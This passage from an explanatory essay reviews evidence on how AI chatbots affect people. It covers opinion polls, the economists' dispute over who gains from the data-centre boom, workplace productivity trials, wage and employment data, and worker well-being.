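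Opinion polls give a much gloomier picture than $172 billion a year, but most of them ask about something else. The most useful one here comes from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, who asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what using chatbots did for them personally:

| Effect of using chatbots on the person's own | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 30% | 5% | 14% |
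| Knowledge of what is going on | 28% | 5% | 16% |
| Creativity | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| Happiness | 8% | 5% | 36% |
| Relationships | 6% | 7% | 35% |

These are percentages of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. Among those who do, roughly six in ten said chatbots made them more productive, but only about one in six said chatbots made them happier. Nearly three-quarters said chatbots didn't affect their happiness. This is consistent with the trials, most of which found little or no change in mood.

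People can misjudge how a tool affects them, as the Turkish students did when they learned less maths with ChatGPT. But users' accounts suggest why a valuation survey and a happiness survey can disagree so sharply. People will want money to give up a tool that saves them effort, even if they don't think it makes them happy.

When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years instead, the answers were more negative. For themselves, 31% expected AI to have a negative effect and 23% a positive one. For society, the figures were 40% and 16%. Adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older people do, were the most pessimistic about both. In an opt-in poll by YouGov (2026), Americans were also more negative about AI's effect on the economy than about its effect on their own lives, on which they divided fairly evenly.

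Other polls show the same worry about society. Roser compared five surveys of randomly recruited Americans, and in every one more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll the following month, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

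Some of the public's fears about AI extend to their own lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans see more harm than good from AI in their daily lives, even as more of them use it. Opinion was divided on health care, where there is some of the best evidence for specialised systems.

People can find ChatGPT useful and fear AI without contradicting themselves, because "AI" in these poll questions covers weapons, job losses and future systems as well as the assistant on their phones. They might also be right on both points. Consumer surplus measures what users gain and leaves out what other people lose to fake reviews, scams or a flooded job market. The polls show that many users expect such losses. Polling can't establish that the losses are large, but a valuation survey would miss them even if they were.

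*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey that Gallup carried out with Microsoft in 37 countries. Most people felt good about AI, and negative feelings outweighed positive ones in only three places: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Several other Western countries, including the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and Ireland, ranked near the top for worry.

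In the Gallup survey, people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. A Gallup scientist told Gault that the data can't show which explanation is right.

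## Output, pay and jobs

Two economics writers argued in autumn 2026 about whether ordinary Americans get anything from the AI boom. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, the Nobel laureate Krugman (2026) wrote that hardly any of the benefits reach them. Data centres need few staff, and US employment in the official category that includes them has fallen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Business construction has been flat despite the boom. About two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus goes on computing equipment, most of it imported. Krugman also thinks the spending has helped to push up interest rates.

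The economist and blogger Smith (2026) replied to Krugman five days later in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. He pointed out that construction jobs have increased since late 2022, most of all in the trades that data centres need, and that construction workers' pay has risen faster than prices. He added that Krugman had ignored benefits to public finances, the wider economy and consumers.

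Claims about jobs, imports and interest rates can in principle be tested against official statistics, but it is hard to work out what would have happened without AI. Krugman's job category includes several activities besides data centres, and Smith's construction figures include people who build houses. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on business construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs. Data-centre construction could therefore have grown quickly while the total stayed flat.

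AI may have caused part of that fall. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that when the economy is near full employment, heavy borrowing for data centres raises interest rates and crowds out other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* (2026) also reports that data-centre investment pushes rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting this for now.

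Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the overall effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that three-quarters of this was spent on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for US producers. In the model, the building boom raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. He then added the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. With both included, the model put GDP 0.6% higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower, or about half a million fewer people out of work.

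According to the Chinese finance site 金融界, economists at the Federal Reserve put the import share at about half, which would leave twice as much of the spending in the United States. On either figure, Krugman is right that the boom has created few jobs for its size, but "nothing" is too strong. The word is even less accurate for what consumers get, if users' valuations in surveys are anywhere near right.

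Most of this dispute is about the work created by building AI, but other projects, such as bridges, would also have created work. Whether AI itself makes workers better off depends on what happens when they use it.

### Experiments at work

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. The newsletter aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, reports that this group worked 0.8 standard deviations faster. Graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated the group's work 0.4 standard deviations higher, and the weakest writers gained most. People with ChatGPT also enjoyed the tasks more, but a short paid exercise is weak evidence about job satisfaction.

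In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more issues an hour. An earlier version of the paper also found that these agents were less likely to leave, especially if they were new. They may have stayed because they liked the job more, or just because they were better at it.

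This purpose-built assistant suggested replies based on patterns in past conversations, which gave newcomers some of their experienced colleagues' knowledge. Two later experiments show how much the benefit to weaker workers depends on the task.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, with or without a GPT-4.1 assistant. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 small business owners in Kenya for five months. Some owners got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide.

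| Work | Effect on less skilled, experienced or educated people | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 30–35% more issues resolved per hour | Little change for the most skilled, with slightly lower quality |
| Business problem, Argentina | Scores up 1.24 SD | Scores up 0.83 SD |
| Running a business, Kenya | Results about 8–10% worse | Results about 15% better |

In Argentina, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. In Kenya it widened the gap between strong and weak businesses, and the average effect on revenue and profit was not statistically significant. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, gives the likely reason. Weaker entrepreneurs more often acted on generic advice that didn't suit their business, while stronger ones got suggestions that fitted their circumstances.

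A support agent can often see when an assistant's suggestion doesn't answer the customer's question. But a shopkeeper who follows bad advice to cut prices may not discover the mistake for months, and rejecting the advice beforehand takes good judgment. People with the least expertise can therefore gain the most from an assistant that is usually right, but they can also be hurt the most when they have to judge its advice themselves.

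In the Argentine study, the education gap came back almost in full when the researchers took the assistant away. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 software engineers who were using an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI learned less, scoring 50% on a test afterwards compared with 67% for those without, and they saved only about two minutes. The experiment was small, but the result resembles the Turkish students' losses in maths.

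### Programmers who thought they were faster

Some of the largest workplace trials involve programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials covering nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding tool completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), and less experienced developers gained more. But the success rate of attempts to assemble the code into a working program fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity may have been trial and error.

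By contrast, AI made experienced developers 19% slower in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study by Becker, Rush and colleagues at the AI evaluation group METR. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks, which 16 developers carried out in projects they knew well. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so that figure is a poor guide to AI's effect on developers' speed now.

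The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If people can be this wrong about their own speed, surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may be unreliable.

Executives may also overestimate the gains from AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders of US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the leaders perceived larger gains than could be measured. Some of the difference could be real improvement that hasn't yet led to sales.

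### Where the saved time goes

Even workers who really are faster don't necessarily produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week. These recent users reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20%.

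The correlation between time saved and increase in output was practically zero (0.008). If people had put the saved time into extra work, those who saved most should have increased their output most. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly kept the time as leisure on the job. Suppose a clerk finishes a report at three instead of four and spends the hour chatting with a colleague. Her day is better, but her employer has the same report and GDP hasn't changed.

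The survey can't establish this as firmly as a trial could. People estimated both the time they saved and the change in their output, and random errors in these estimates would pull the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, and four in ten of those said they weren't yet used to it, so some of the missing output may appear with practice.

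Workers also shifted time between tasks. This can matter as much to their well-being as an extra hour of rest, because AI may take over either the dull parts of a job or the parts that made it worth doing. A designer who spends less time drawing and more time checking AI-generated drawings may finish earlier but enjoy her work less.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025, revised March 2026), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of AI use to government data, including pay records, on 25,000 Danish workers. They worked in eleven occupations that AI was likely to affect, at 7,000 workplaces.

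In firms that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 28% used it every day. About a fifth said it saved them more than an hour a day. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that earnings, wages and recorded hours had changed by almost the same amount for users and non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

This fits the Korean findings. The clerk who chats from three to four o'clock still has the same recorded hours and the same salary.

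About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster, but too few switched to affect average earnings. People who change jobs may be unusually ambitious, so AI might not have caused their raises.

Comparing users with non-users can't detect a rise or fall in pay that AI caused for everyone in an occupation. Danish unions and employers also negotiate much of the country's pay collectively, which could delay any effect. The tools of 2023 and 2024 were also far weaker than today's.

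*How AI Is Affecting Productivity and Jobs in Europe* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses data on more than 12,000 European firms and estimates that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with higher wages and no short-run loss of jobs. The gains were larger in firms that spent more on training. The firms answered surveys between 2019 and 2024, so much of their AI must predate ChatGPT, and some of the benefit probably came from specialised systems.

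### Fewer openings for beginners

AI might make it harder for newcomers to find jobs even if people who already have jobs keep them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for this pattern in records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, but experienced workers saw no such fall.

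In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses data up to June, the gap had grown to 19%. This figure compares employment in the more and less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If both groups had started at 1,000 and the less exposed group had grown to 1,100, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 890. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks. The three economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

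The main objection to blaming AI is timing. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply that March, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied that exposed occupations are not especially sensitive to interest rates. When they compared workers within the same firm at the same time, the decline was statistically significant only from 2024, when AI was much better and more widely used. That timing makes an effect of AI more plausible, but something else probably caused the earlier fall. In the August revision, they add that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in the ADP records than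 in national surveys. They call their results early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

Studies disagree on whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. SIEPR reports that since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that it rose more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people took longer to find a new job. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure exposure in different ways. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that the measures give conflicting results, and that some clerical jobs rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it.

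Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in the summer of 2026, when AI use at work may first have been wide enough to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were much the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking.

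Those results are compatible with the 19% gap. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed, so she adds to the gap in software jobs but not to unemployment. She may also earn less and be disappointed with her life. There is good evidence that young people's prospects in exposed occupations have worsened, and moderate evidence that AI is now one of the reasons.

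Unemployment is likely to do more harm than the lost wages alone. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, 1998) followed German workers over several years and found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction by far more than the fall in income could explain. The harm to a small number of people kept out of work could therefore outweigh the benefit of slightly easier days for many others.

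### What the national figures show

If AI is making work much more efficient, output per hour should eventually rise across the economy. US productivity has grown faster lately, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review for the Federal Reserve, staff members Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects on productivity so far and small, mixed effects on employment. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity growth seems to have begun before generative AI spread. They expect large and lasting gains eventually. For now, demand from data centres has raised the prices of goods such as memory chips enough to add to overall inflation, so some households are paying higher prices before they benefit from the boom.

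Brynjolfsson interprets the same economy more favourably. In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, he estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. New data had lowered the count of jobs by about 403,000 while output stayed strong, so each worker had produced more than economists thought. He believes that firms spend the first years of a new technology reorganising and learning, which holds productivity down, and that the benefits are now arriving.

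Furman had been sceptical but came round to this view in March. In November he said he believed AI had begun to raise productivity a little, but he called the signs debatable and visible only "if you squint".

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI. But a few industries account for most of the national improvement, and differences in AI use explain little of it.

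A rough calculation also suggests that AI can't be the whole explanation. The St. Louis Fed estimated in 2025 that generative AI had raised US productivity by at most 1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release. That is about half a percentage point a year, compared with the 1.3-point jump in annual growth that Brynjolfsson describes. The estimate could easily be too high for that period because it relies on workers' own reports of time saved. However, AI has since become more capable and more widely used. Even half a point a year would be several times what Acemoglu's calculation predicts.

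### Why faster work may not raise pay or satisfaction

A large gain on one task can be a small gain for a whole job. Suppose writing takes up a fifth of an office worker's week and AI halves the time it takes. She saves at most 10% of her week, and less if she then waits for a manager to approve each document. If only a third of the office's staff use AI this way, the office saves about 3% of its working time.

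A worker's pay won't necessarily rise even if she produces more. In Conversable Economist's *AI and jobs interview with David Autor* (2026), Autor, a labour economist at MIT, gives one reason. Employers pay people for expertise, and when a machine can do what someone spent years learning, that expertise loses much of its value. The call-centre assistant gave beginners some of the skills of experienced agents. This helps beginners, but an employer who can get expert results from a beginner has less reason to pay an expert more. The rest of the gain may go to customers through lower prices or to the company's owners.

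Modest raises also do little for life satisfaction. Suppose doubling someone's income raises their score on the ten-point Cantril ladder by half a point. A 2% raise, the largest average effect consistent with the Danish data, would then add about 0.014 points, which is too little for a survey of ordinary size to detect. Workers are more likely to notice easier work, duller tasks or a new fear of losing their jobs.

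### Job satisfaction and health

In the Korean survey, Suh and Oh found that workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs, even if they produced no more than before. But relatively few workers were clearly better off once the economists also considered whether AI had left them with more fulfilling tasks. People who like their jobs may also be more willing to experiment with AI and to speak well of it.

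Evidence on health covers a longer period but an older kind of AI. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used repeated German surveys of the same people between 2000 and 2020. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after firms began to adopt it. Exposure had no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with life or work. Workers' ratings of their own health improved slightly, mostly among those without a degree, possibly because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

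When the economists instead used workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI, greater exposure was associated with slightly lower satisfaction with life and work. This may be because workers who feel threatened by AI notice it more, or because the occupational measure missed people whose jobs had changed.

Both results come from before ChatGPT, when the AI in German workplaces was mostly specialised. Machines that inspect parts or move pallets can reduce workers' physical strain. Office work involves little physical strain, so there is less reason to expect a general assistant to improve health in the same way.
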